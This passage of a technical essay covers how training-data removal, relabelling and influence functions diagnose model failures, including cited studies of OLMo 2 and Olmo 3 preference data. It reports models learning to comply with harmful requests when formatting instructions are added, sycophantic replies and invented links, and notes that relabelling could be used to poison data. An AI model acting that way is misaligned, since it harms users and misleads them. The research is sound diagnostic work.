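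Simple regression shows why. When a model predicts y as βx, the best-fitting slope is β = Σxy / Σx². Write r = y − βx for the amount by which the model misses an example. Removing a set S lowers the slope by exactly

(sum of x·r over S) / (sum of x² over the examples that remain).

For the earlier numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, every x is 1 and β is the mean. The 4 is 3 above the mean, and removing it leaves three examples, so the formula gives 3/3 = 1, which matches the true change in the mean.

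The top of the fraction is a simple sum, but the bottom shrinks with each removal, so every example removed increases the effect of the others. Suppose that a dataset contains c identical copies of an example and that each copy accounts for a share h of the total Σx². The effect of removing all the copies, divided by the effect of removing one, is

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) derive this ratio for linear regression in general in *Most Influential Subset Selection* and call the effect amplification. With four copies and h = 0.2, the ratio is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16. An example that looks unimportant when removed alone can therefore belong to a very influential group. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. The shape-and-colour data are at that extreme because the items are interchangeable and together make up the whole dataset.

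Effects can also cancel. Hu and colleagues construct cases in which the two examples with the largest individual effects shift the prediction in the same direction, yet removing both changes it less than removing one of them. Starting with the most influential example and then adding others is also unreliable. In one small dataset from Konrad and Kuschnig, the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. Their algorithm finds the most influential set exactly and quickly, but it depends on the regression formula above, which does not hold for neural networks.

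In practice the sums are often more accurate than this theory suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of related examples from five datasets, between 0.25% and 25% of the data at a time, and retrained a logistic regression model. The summed scores usually underestimated the effects, but their ranking of the groups closely matched the true ranking, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They also constructed data on which the sums had the wrong sign, and could not fully explain why the sums were so much more accurate on real data. Their models were far simpler than language models, for which a type of data can be indispensable even when its average score is near zero, as the experiment with worked examples showed.

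In the same work, Koh and colleagues used a dataset labelled by short programs, each of which applied a rule of thumb to texts about chemicals and diseases. They measured how much each program's labels affected the model. A program's influence increased with the number of texts it labelled, but not with the accuracy of its labels. The predicted effects ranked the programs in exactly the same order as retraining, so estimation error does not explain this result. Each program gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that had labelled many texts changed the balance between the two classes.

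### Causes that are missing from the data

Ranking or removing training examples cannot identify examples that were never in the data. In the shape-and-colour example, if shape was intended, the natural explanation of the failure is that no training item had a shape and colour that called for different labels. Similarly, even a perfect ranking of the ordinary chats in Anthropic's safety data would not have listed the missing examples of tool use.

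Attribution methods can estimate the effect of adding an example, as Koh and colleagues point out, although the estimates tend to be too large. To do this, the developer has to propose both the new input and its label, so the calculation includes the intended label only because the developer supplied it.

The estimate is also least reliable where it is most needed. The new item (1, −2) would move the weights in a direction that no training item constrains, so the average loss is flat in that direction and H has no inverse. The calculation then depends on the damping constant, λ. For small λ, the influence score of the new item on its own prediction is roughly 5/λ, so halving this arbitrary constant would roughly double the score.

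Philosophers face a similar problem when they treat absences as causes. Suppose someone's flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen had. Most people blame the gardener and not the Queen, because watering the flowers was the gardener's job. Similarly, many possible training examples would have prevented a given failure, and which of them count as a gap in the data depends on what the developers should have collected.

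Philosophers disagree about what follows from such cases. Lewis held that all the absences are causes and that people mention only the relevant ones. Others hold that what is normal or expected helps determine what counts as a cause. Peter Menzies used the term "counterfactual isomorphs" for pairs of situations that have the same pattern of dependence but seem to have different causes. The two readings of the shape-and-colour example closely resemble such a pair.

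Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reply that the supposed pairs come from descriptions that leave out something essential or include possibilities nobody takes seriously. The description of the shape-and-colour example leaves out the intended labels. A developer has to add them to reach a diagnosis, whichever view is right about causation in general.

### The learner stays the same

Every removal test changes the data and keeps the learner the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the change in the data. This makes it a fair experiment on the data, but researchers have to vary the learner to measure its contribution. In the example, the scale of the colour feature mattered as much as the labels, but every removal test kept the scale at 2, so none of them showed its effect.

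Changing only the random seed can change how an agent generalizes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) ran a simplified version of the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained 100 agents, identical except for the random seed, to reach a yellow line. When the agents then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem.

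This is probably because the agents saw yellow as a combination of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line through the green channel would go to the green line, while one that had used the red channel would go to the gem. All the agents had the same reward rule. But the seed also determined which mazes they trained in, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data.

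Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after retraining with a different seed. The warning applies to removal tests as much as to influence scores.

### Repair by removal

So far, removal has mostly failed to reveal a cause. It can also mislead when it repairs a failure, because a developer may infer that the removed examples had wrong labels. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) provides good evidence against this inference.

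The researchers studied classifiers that work well on average but badly for some groups. In one task, the model judged from a photograph whether a person was old or young. Old men and young women were over-represented in the training data, so the model could use gender as a clue and fail on old women and young men. The researchers used an attribution method called TRAK to estimate how much each training example helped or harmed the predictions for each group. For each example, they averaged these estimates across the groups, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss. They then removed the examples whose average was negative and retrained the model.

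The table shows the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. CelebA-Age is the task just described. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair; in Waterbirds, whether a bird is a landbird or a waterbird; and in MultiNLI, how two sentences are logically related. Random balancing discards examples at random until all the groups are the same size.

| Dataset | All data | Removal guided by attribution | Random balancing |
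|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

Random balancing ignores whether labels are correct, yet it achieved nearly all of the improvement on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, but the label depends only on the bird. Removing correctly labelled landbirds on land helps by changing the mix of examples. It weakens the link between background and label, so the model is less likely to rely on the background.

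Attribution was still useful. On CelebA-Age, balancing the groups meant discarding 30,000 of 50,000 examples. Attribution-guided removal did better and discarded only about 10,000. On MultiNLI, random balancing hardly helped. The scores therefore identified examples particularly harmful to the worst-off groups.

Some of those examples may have been mislabelled. Jain and colleagues looked at the types of photograph with the most negative scores in CelebA-Age, such as "young" people with gray hair, and found labelling errors in a large fraction of the examples they sampled. The error they describe is platinum blond hair labelled as gray, but the age classifier did not train on hair-colour labels, so it is unclear how many age labels were wrong. Removing the five lowest-scoring types raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 56.7% to 68.4%. Wrong labels and an unbalanced mix of people may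 both have contributed to the original failure, and the improvement does not show how much each contributed.

A removal test cannot separate these explanations because it takes away an example's input along with its label. Some philosophers, including Schaffer, hold that every causal claim involves a comparison between what happened and some alternative. Suppose a woman steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving the shop without it, but made no difference compared with paying for the same cake. Removing a training example is like leaving without the cake. To find out whether the label was responsible, a developer has to keep the input and change only the label.

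A removal test establishes that the removed examples had a causal effect on the behaviour, given this learner and the rest of the data. This holds whether the labels were right or wrong. The test also gives the developer a shorter list of examples to compare with the intended labels, as when Jain and colleagues narrowed 50,000 photographs to a few suspicious types.

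## Correcting labels instead of removing examples

A relabelling test keeps every input, unlike a removal test. It changes some labels and retrains the model, so any difference in behaviour comes from the labels. In the shape-and-colour example, setting the labels to the intended ones was the only change that distinguished the two diagnoses.

### The formula for relabelling

Changing an example's label from y to y′ amounts to removing (x, y) and adding (x, y′). The old version loses its weight of 1/N and the new version gains it. To first order, the behaviour changes by

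−(1/N) ∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(x, y′; θ*) − ∇ℓ(x, y; θ*)].

The removal formula is the same except that the brackets contain only −∇ℓ(x, y; θ*). The predicted effect of relabelling is the difference between the influence scores of the relabelled example and the original (new minus old), divided by N.

In the earlier example of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the designers might have intended the last number to be 2. At the trained value, θ* = 1, the gradient is 1 − 4 = −3 under the old label and 1 − 2 = −1 under the new one. The difference is 2, so the formula predicts a change of −¼ × 2 = −0.5. Retraining on 0, 0, 0 and 2 lowers the mean from 1 to 0.5, exactly as predicted.

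The removal estimate for the same data was off by a quarter. The relabelling estimate is more accurate here because the curvature of a squared loss depends only on the inputs, so H stays the same. For the regression slope β = Σxy / Σx², new labels change only the numerator. The effects of relabelling several examples therefore add up exactly, whereas removing examples also shrinks the denominator, which amplifies their combined effect. In neural networks the formula is only an approximation.

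Removing an example and correcting its label also lead to different models. With the wrong label, the mean is 1, which is 0.5 too high. Correcting the label gives 0.5. Removing the example gives 0, which is 0.5 too low, so removal replaces one error with another of the same size. Half of the change from removal comes from taking away the wrong label, and half from losing a legitimate data point with a value of 2.

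The developer has to supply the new label, y′. Changing the 4 to 2 lowers the mean by 0.5 even if the 4 was correct.

### The smallest set of labels that flips a prediction

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, use the formula to look for the fewest training labels that would have to change to flip a model's prediction on a test item. Their algorithm estimates the effect of relabelling each training example, then adds up the estimates, largest first, until the total is enough to move the predicted probability across the decision threshold. In tests with logistic regression on loan applications, film reviews, essays, hate speech and tweets, changing fewer than 2% of the labels was often enough. The estimates were rough, however. When the algorithm found a set, relabelling it and retraining the model flipped the prediction in only 51% to 87%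 of cases, depending on the dataset.

One proposed use is to let people contest automated decisions. The researchers deliberately flipped 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in the hate speech data. For each of two harmless comments that the model then misclassified, the algorithm found a single training text whose correction would have reversed the result. In both cases, the researchers had flipped that text's label.

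But relabelling a small set of examples can also reverse a prediction when nobody has tampered with the labels. On data without added errors, a reversal took an average of 67 relabellings or 440 removals for the loan data, 139 or 637 for the film reviews, and 49 or 412 for hate speech. Relabelling needs fewer examples because it reverses an example's influence on the model, while removal only eliminates it. The algorithm can also find such a set for a correct prediction, and Yang and colleagues warn that someone could use it to overturn a just decision by mislabelling good data.

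The relabelling sets are not especially rich in wrong labels either. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, then computed sets for the test items that the model got wrong. Judging by the average counts, only about 34% of the loan examples in these sets had flipped labels, hardly more than in the data as a whole, compared with 63% in the sets chosen by the better of two removal algorithms. For film reviews, the shares were 38% for relabelling and 46% for removal. Relabelling had the higher share only for hate speech, with 87% against 83%. Yang and colleagues count the smaller size of the relabelling sets as an advantage, since there are fewer suspicious examples to inspect, but relabelling an example can have a large effect on a prediction whether or not its label was wrong.

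Label errors that followed a rule showed up more clearly in the relabelling set. The researchers gave each loan applicant a meaningless tag, X or Y, and falsely labelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. When the model misjudged an applicant with tag X, these false labels made up 60% of the relabelling set on average, compared with 23% when it misjudged an applicant with tag Y.

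### Why swapping a preference pair does more than removing it

The alternative label is obvious when there are only two categories, but someone would have to write a new sample answer to replace a wrong one. Preference pairs, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, are easy to relabel because the developer can swap the two responses. However, swapping them has a larger effect than removing the pair, even when the original label was right.

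DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on such pairs and compares it throughout with a frozen reference copy from before training. Call the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The margin of a pair is

m = b · {[log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)] − [log π₀(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁻)]},

where π is the probability under the model, π₀ is the probability under the reference copy, and b is a positive constant. A positive margin means that the model favours the chosen response more than the reference copy does. The loss is −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient, which an appendix to *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out, is

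−(1 − σ(m)) ∇m.

Removing the pair takes this gradient away, which is a change of (1 − σ(m)) ∇m. Swapping the responses turns m into −m, and the gradient becomes σ(m) ∇m. The change from the old gradient to the new one is

σ(m) ∇m + (1 − σ(m)) ∇m = ∇m.

The effect of swapping divided by the effect of removing is therefore 1/(1 − σ(m)), or 1 + eᵐ. At the start of DPO training the model and the reference copy are identical, so every margin is zero and the ratio is exactly 2. The ratio is about 8.4 for a pair that the model has learned well, with a margin of 2, and about 1.1 for a pair with a margin of −2.

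None of these quantities depends on which response the designers would have chosen. If removing a group of pairs weakens a behaviour, swapping their labels should weaken it more, at least while the changes are small. The same holds for reward models that learn from pairs, because their usual loss has the same form.

The extra force helps when the label really is wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) applies a reversed update to pairs that look swapped, treats ambiguous pairs as ties and defers low-confidence pairs. Removing the reversal was one of the two changes that hurt performance most. However, the method uses the model's own margins to identify swapped pairs, so it would presumably miss a mistake that most of the labels share.

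### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, gives the most detailed comparison of removing and swapping pairs. It was published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The paper examines OLMo 2 7B, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the model's training data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them in their plain form, but often complied when the user added an instruction about length, tone or format. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

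To find the pairs responsible, the researchers built a probe for the behaviour. Another language model wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 150 that got a harmful answer only from the model after DPO, and only with the added instruction. They then fed the answers from before and after DPO to the pre-DPO model, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The probe was the mean of the 150 differences. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its answers to the same requests without one.

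The DPO dataset contained about 378,000 pairs. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the rejected response from the average for the chosen one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the probe's direction, and tested the ranking by retraining from the pre-DPO model. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts from real conversations and counted the answers that a second language model judged harmful.

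Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the same pairs cut it by 78%. The first-order estimate that swapping has twice the effect of removal cannot hold at this scale, because twice 63% is more than 100%.

The researchers also compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, a language model judged how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other was LESS, the method based on gradient similarity, which they adapted to DPO. The probe did best at 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better at the smallest number of removals. Ranking the full dataset cost roughly $30 with the probe (about 12 hours on one H100 processor), $320 with LESS (128 hours), and $500 in fees with the judge.

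The $30 does not include building the probe. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the added instruction, from both versions of the model. A judge had to score all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as it scored to rank the whole dataset directly. The probe therefore saves money only if a developer already has one or can build one from far fewer samples.

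A third repair gave the largest reduction in harmful answers, 84%. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. For each model, the researchers computed the share of its chosen responses that appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from the four models with the largest shares. Each ranking method picked a different four, and the best choice came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 differences separately and keeps the closest match. This repair discards pairs regardless of their labels. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would discard about 37% of the pairs, so its result is not directly comparable with that of removing 30,000.

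Filtering did not noticeably affect the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score, and the drop grew with the number of swapped pairs. Both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Removing examples does not usually work this well. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for most of the behaviours it examined in OLMo's earlier stage of fine-tuning, no attribution method did better than random removal.

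### Whether the pairs were mislabelled

Xiao and Aranguri think the result of swapping suggests that the data contained systematically mislabelled pairs. They may well be right, but the best evidence comes from reading the pairs. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for crude, sexual or mocking material about real people or fictional characters. The chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. If the designers wanted the model to refuse such requests, all five labels were wrong.

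The labeling procedure makes such errors plausible. For each prompt, several of the 20 models wrote a response, and GPT-4o graded the responses against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and a randomly picked one of the others became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave much weight to following detailed instructions, it could easily have graded a compliant answer above a refusal. People at Ai2 would then have approved the procedure without approving those particular labels.

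The labels were also inconsistent. When the researchers grouped training pairs by their similarity to changes in the model's behaviour, two groups matched harmful requests that the model had learned to accept. The chosen responses complied in one group and refused in the other. If a single policy covers both groups, at least one must contain wrong labels, but identifying them requires checking the policy.

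The bottom of the ranking is a reason for caution. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. One of the prompts asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which most developers would presumably want a model to write. Its label was probably wrong, yet the probe ranked the pair among those that most opposed the harmful behaviour. The ranking separates pairs by whether they encourage compliance or refusal, not by whether their labels are right.

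If swapping labels reduces harmful behaviour, that is very little evidence that the labels were wrong. In some pairs, the chosen response might answer a harmless request that has strict formatting rules, while the rejected response needlessly refuses. The label is right, but the pair may have helped teach the model to comply when instructions are detailed. Swapping the label would teach the model to refuse, and harmful answers would probably become rarer. In one experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reversing correct labels removed the behaviour. The small drop in mathematics performance after swapping also suggests that some of the original labels had favoured the better response.

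Wrong labels would not fully explain the behaviour either. After DPO the model still refused the plain requests, so it had not simply learned to comply with everything harmful. Many of the highest-ranked prompts contained detailed instructions about tone and format, and the model apparently learned to associate such instructions with compliance.

A better test would begin with a written standard for which requests the model should refuse. Annotators would apply it to a mixture of high-ranked and randomly chosen pairs, with the two responses in random order and the recorded labels hidden. Researchers could then compare the share of wrong labels among the high-ranked pairs with the share in the whole dataset. Annotators would need to read only a few hundred of the 30,000 pairs to estimate these shares, and a language model that agreed with the annotators on that sample could judge the rest.

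The developer would then retrain the model after swapping only the pairs judged wrong. As a control, they would instead swap an equal number of pairs that had similar probe scores but were judged right, and retrain. If wrong labels caused the behaviour, the first swap should remove most of it and the second should do much less. If both swaps worked equally well, the improvement would come from the direction of the pairs rather than from correcting errors. Counting refusals of harmless requests would also help, because a model that refuses more of everything would look safer on a test containing only harmful requests.

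### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire later found similar pairs in Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how DPO on this dataset would change a model before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that each roughly match a concept. They measured whether each group of related features was more active in chosen or rejected responses, and predicted that DPO would strengthen or weaken it accordingly.

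The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed after training (R² = 0.9), and 58% for behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt. One prediction was that the model would become less safe, because in many pairs the chosen response complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction. After DPO, the models did refuse fewer harmful requests. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, describes other surprises, including flattering replies to people with nonsensical theories of physics and responses full of invented links.

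These predictions concern the direction in which the recorded labels push a model, which may not be the direction the designers wanted. In this case the designers, Ai2 (2026), call the change in behaviour unwanted and report that Goodfire traced part of it to pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. This is stronger evidence of label errors in this dataset than a ranking alone would be. But Ai2 was judging the model's behaviour, and did not state which response it would have chosen in each pair.

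Bhalla and colleagues also compared several repairs. Filtering can at most stop the model from learning a behaviour from the data. Reward shaping leaves the labels unchanged and adds or subtracts a score for a chosen concept during training, which can push the model beyond anything it would have learned from the data. Of the methods they tried, reward shaping most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

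The repairs were less successful for behaviours confined to particular kinds of prompt. Of the four such behaviours the researchers targeted, only the invented links became reliably rarer. The model kept writing one odd type of fan fiction even after the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found a larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage, which correcting the preference labels would not have changed.

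### Finding annotator bias

Influence functions can also help find wrong labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the nines as fours in a set of images of handwritten fours and nines. They scored each training image by how much it contributed to the model's errors on test images. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

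Correctly labelled images can also get high scores. In the original data, a model misread a 4 as a 2, and the most harmful training images were correctly labelled 2s that resembled the 4. Deleting or relabelling them would have damaged the dataset.

Human preferences are harder to check because annotators' errors often follow a pattern. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed some labels in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs to favour longer or more sycophantic answers, then trained reward models on the pairs. To find the reversed labels, they computed each pair's influence on the loss for a separate validation set. The validation set for length contained pairs in which the better answer was also shorter.

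The scores ranked a reversed pair above an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers used validation pairs in which the longer answer was better, the figure for length fell to 20%, so the unaltered pair usually ranked higher. The validation set supplies the intended labels here, so the same training data can look biased or sound depending on which validation pairs are used.

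Min and colleagues also ran the kind of blind check that the OLMo 2 study lacks. They computed influence scores for the original labels and gave the 100 most suspicious pairs to four annotators, two of them co-authors, who did not see those labels. For the length test, the annotators disagreed with 47 labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100, they disagreed with only 13. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 labels in the suspicious group and 33 in the random one. The scores helped to find doubtful labels, but swapping the labels of all 100 suspicious pairs in the length test would have corrupted 38 good labels to fix 47 bad ones.

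Their retraining experiment shows how misleading a successful swap can be. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, then swapped the labels of the most suspicious pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer.

| Training data | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | 49.9% | 44.9% |
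| 3.28% of pairs swapped | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 6.56% of pairs swapped | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% of pairs swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Swapping as many pairs as the researchers had corrupted gave almost the same accuracy as restoring the original labels. But most of the swapped pairs were probably not the corrupted ones, since the method's average precision (roughly the share of flagged pairs that were actually corrupted) was only 0.24. Swapping 50% more pairs raised accuracy on the first set well above the accuracy with the original labels.

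Min and colleagues suggest that the extra swaps corrected biases already present in the data, and the blind check partly supports this. But accuracy on the other set fell steadily, as expected if the swaps also trained the model to favor short answers. Accuracy on the two sets combined stayed between 47% and 49% for every version, no better than guessing, so most of the apparent improvement was a shift from one kind of error to another.

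The same scores can be used to correct an annotator's rule instead of individual labels. In a simulation, a labeler called Bob weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently from an expert called Alice. Bob labeled 8,218 pairs and Alice labeled 432. The researchers scored Bob's pairs by their influence on the loss on Alice's pairs, then fitted new weights that separated the helpful half from the harmful half. This raised Bob's agreement with Alice by 15.8%, and the method worked reasonably well with only about 50 of Alice's labels. However, both labelers used the same underlying ratings, while real annotators may disagree about whether an answer is correct.

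## Telling types of data error apart by their pattern of influence

A training example affects a model's predictions on many inputs. A single influence score, or a total over many inputs, hides most of the pattern in these effects. A wrong label might harm predictions on similar inputs, while a correct label on an unusual input might improve predictions on a few similar inputs and not change the rest. If different faults produce different patterns, developers could use them to work out what is wrong with an example as well as how much it matters.

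### An example's influence on itself

The simplest detector of this kind uses the model's prediction on just one input, the training example itself. If the behaviour B is minus the example's own loss (for a classifier, the log-probability of the recorded label), the influence score becomes

I(z, z) = ∇ℓ(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

This is the example's self-influence. It is high when the model fits the example badly and few other examples constrain the parameters in the direction this one pulls them. For the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, the 4 has a self-influence of (−3)² = 9, and each 0 has a self-influence of 1.

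Koh and Liang tested self-influence in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 spam and non-spam emails, then simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects any flipped label. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the data faster than starting with the highest loss or going in random order. The ranking is attractive to developers because it needs no trusted labels. It can also find labeling errors that nobody introduced deliberately. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes handwritten digits with high self-influence that are labeled 3 but look more like malformed 8s.

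Random flips are the easiest errors to find, because a flipped label usually disagrees with the labels of many similar examples. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared four detectors based on TracIn scores. Self-influence was the best at finding random errors, but it did substantially worse when errors were rare or affected only one class.

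Errors that follow a rule are harder still. In one experiment, *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) labelled every email containing "deal" as spam. These emails made up 18% of the data, and only 2.7% of them already had that label. Ranking emails by influence did poorly on such systematic errors, and ranking them by loss became unreliable when there were many errors. As in the shape-and-colour example, removing one such email changes little, because the model still learns the same rule from the others.

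### Why rare examples look mislabelled

Self-influence can also be high when the label is right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization in a way that amounts to measuring self-influence by retraining:

mem(i) = P(the model gives xᵢ the label yᵢ after training on all the data) − P(it does so after training without example i).

The probabilities allow for randomness in training. If the model gets an example right 95% of the time when trained on it and 10% of the time when trained without it, the example's memorization value is 0.85.

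Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, many of them rare, such as an uncommon species of bird. In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups appear only once. If such a subgroup makes up roughly 1/n of all cases, another example of it may well appear at test time, so memorizing the training example improves accuracy. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorizing the example barely improves accuracy. One example is not enough to determine how common its subgroup is, so the most accurate learning algorithm has to memorize both kinds.

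A learner that does not memorize can have a much higher error rate. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples would each be the only one from their subgroup. With ten classes, a learner that did not fit these examples well would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

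The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common subgroup, a developer can infer the right label from the other members. If it is the only member, the training data may contain no evidence that the label is wrong. The developer then needs outside help, for instance from someone who can recognize the bird.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with the rest. This avoided retraining without each example in turn. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the examples had a memorization value of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual images, outliers and mislabelled images. Removing the memorized 32% lowered accuracy by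 about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. A developer who deleted everything with high self-influence would therefore lose a lot of useful data.

An example's influence on other inputs helps to show whether it is useful. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image. Of the 1,462 test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, uses this kind of influence to distinguish mislabelled examples from useful rare ones. Both have high self-influence, but the useful ones also strongly help with at least one test example. This works only if the test set contains a suitable match, so a valuable rare example can still look useless.

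Detectors based on a model's confidence also tend to give rare examples low trust scores. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) built a toy dataset in which one class made up 10% of the data and each class had five wrong labels. A standard detector gave its lowest trust scores to the minority class. After they calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it was right on separate data, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

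In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 scores for how hard an example is to learn. Random label errors were much easier to detect than unusual but valid images, or than label errors that depend on the image, such as labelling a car as a truck. They warn that a developer cannot use these scores to identify which type of difficulty a dataset contains.

### What a model learns late and forgets early

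A model's predictions during training provide more evidence than its final state. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) uses them to separate mislabelled medical images from hard ones with correct labels. The model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, can stay high for both. After each pass through the data, the method therefore counts an image's entropy as positive if the model's prediction matches the recorded label and negative otherwise, then adds up these values over training. A hard but correct image often starts out negative and turns positive as the model learns, while a mislabelled image typically stays negative. To set a threshold, the researchers deliberately mislabel some images by moving them into a made-up class, then average their scores.

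In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) instead measure how quickly a model forgets each example. They split the training data in half and train a model on the first half until it fits every example. They then train it on the second half alone and record when it starts to get each example from the first half permanently wrong. The model forgets mislabelled examples quickly, because the second half contains many similar examples with the right label, but forgets rare examples slowly, because little in the second half is similar enough to contradict them.

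In one test, the researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Forgetting time ranked a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the time the model took to learn each image. A simpler measure, the model's confidence in the label summed over the first stage, did about as well (95%). But forgetting time was a better guide to which images to delete. Deleting the images the model forgot first improved accuracy on noisy data, while deleting those it learned last did little better than deleting at random. The method depends on the learning rate in the second stage, since the model may forget nothing if that rate is very low.

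A model can quickly forget an example even when its label is correct. One model trained to tell horses from airplanes soon forgot correctly labeled airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, because it had learned to classify images by their background. Forgetting shows that an example's label conflicts with what the model has inferred from the rest of the data. The label may be wrong, or the model may have learned an unintended rule from correct labels.

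*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a similar signal to find examples that break a shortcut. Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether the trained model changes its answer. In Waterbirds, the blur changed the answer for about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, but for 3.5% of waterbirds on water and 7.3% of landbirds on land. Kumar attributes this to the model memorizing the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers for them fragile.

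Giving the flagged images more weight raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single training run. But a model would presumably memorize mislabelled images in the same way, and giving those more weight would do harm. This test does not distinguish mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones, so it cannot show whether a flagged image should get more weight.

### From a total to a vector

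*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey and benchmark, calls for finer scores than "correct" or "mislabelled", partly because some examples represent a minority or protect against a bias. Myrtakis and colleagues likewise left open how to use influence scores to identify the type of fault. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DeMix*, attempt this directly. For each training example i, they compute its influence on every item j in a validation set of M items and keep all the scores as an influence vector:

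Φᵢ = (I(i, 1), I(i, 2), …, I(i, M)).

A positive entry here means that the training example makes the validation item's recorded label more likely. (The formula printed in the DeMix paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's descriptions of the patterns follow this convention.)

Logistic regression shows where the patterns come from. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let p be the probability that the model gives to an item's recorded label. Substituting the gradients into the influence formula gives

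I(i, j) = yᵢyⱼ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) xⱼᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

The product yᵢyⱼ is positive if the two labels agree and negative if they differ. The factors 1 − pᵢ and 1 − pⱼ measure how badly the model fits the two items. The last factor measures how similar the inputs are, after allowing for the rest of the data.
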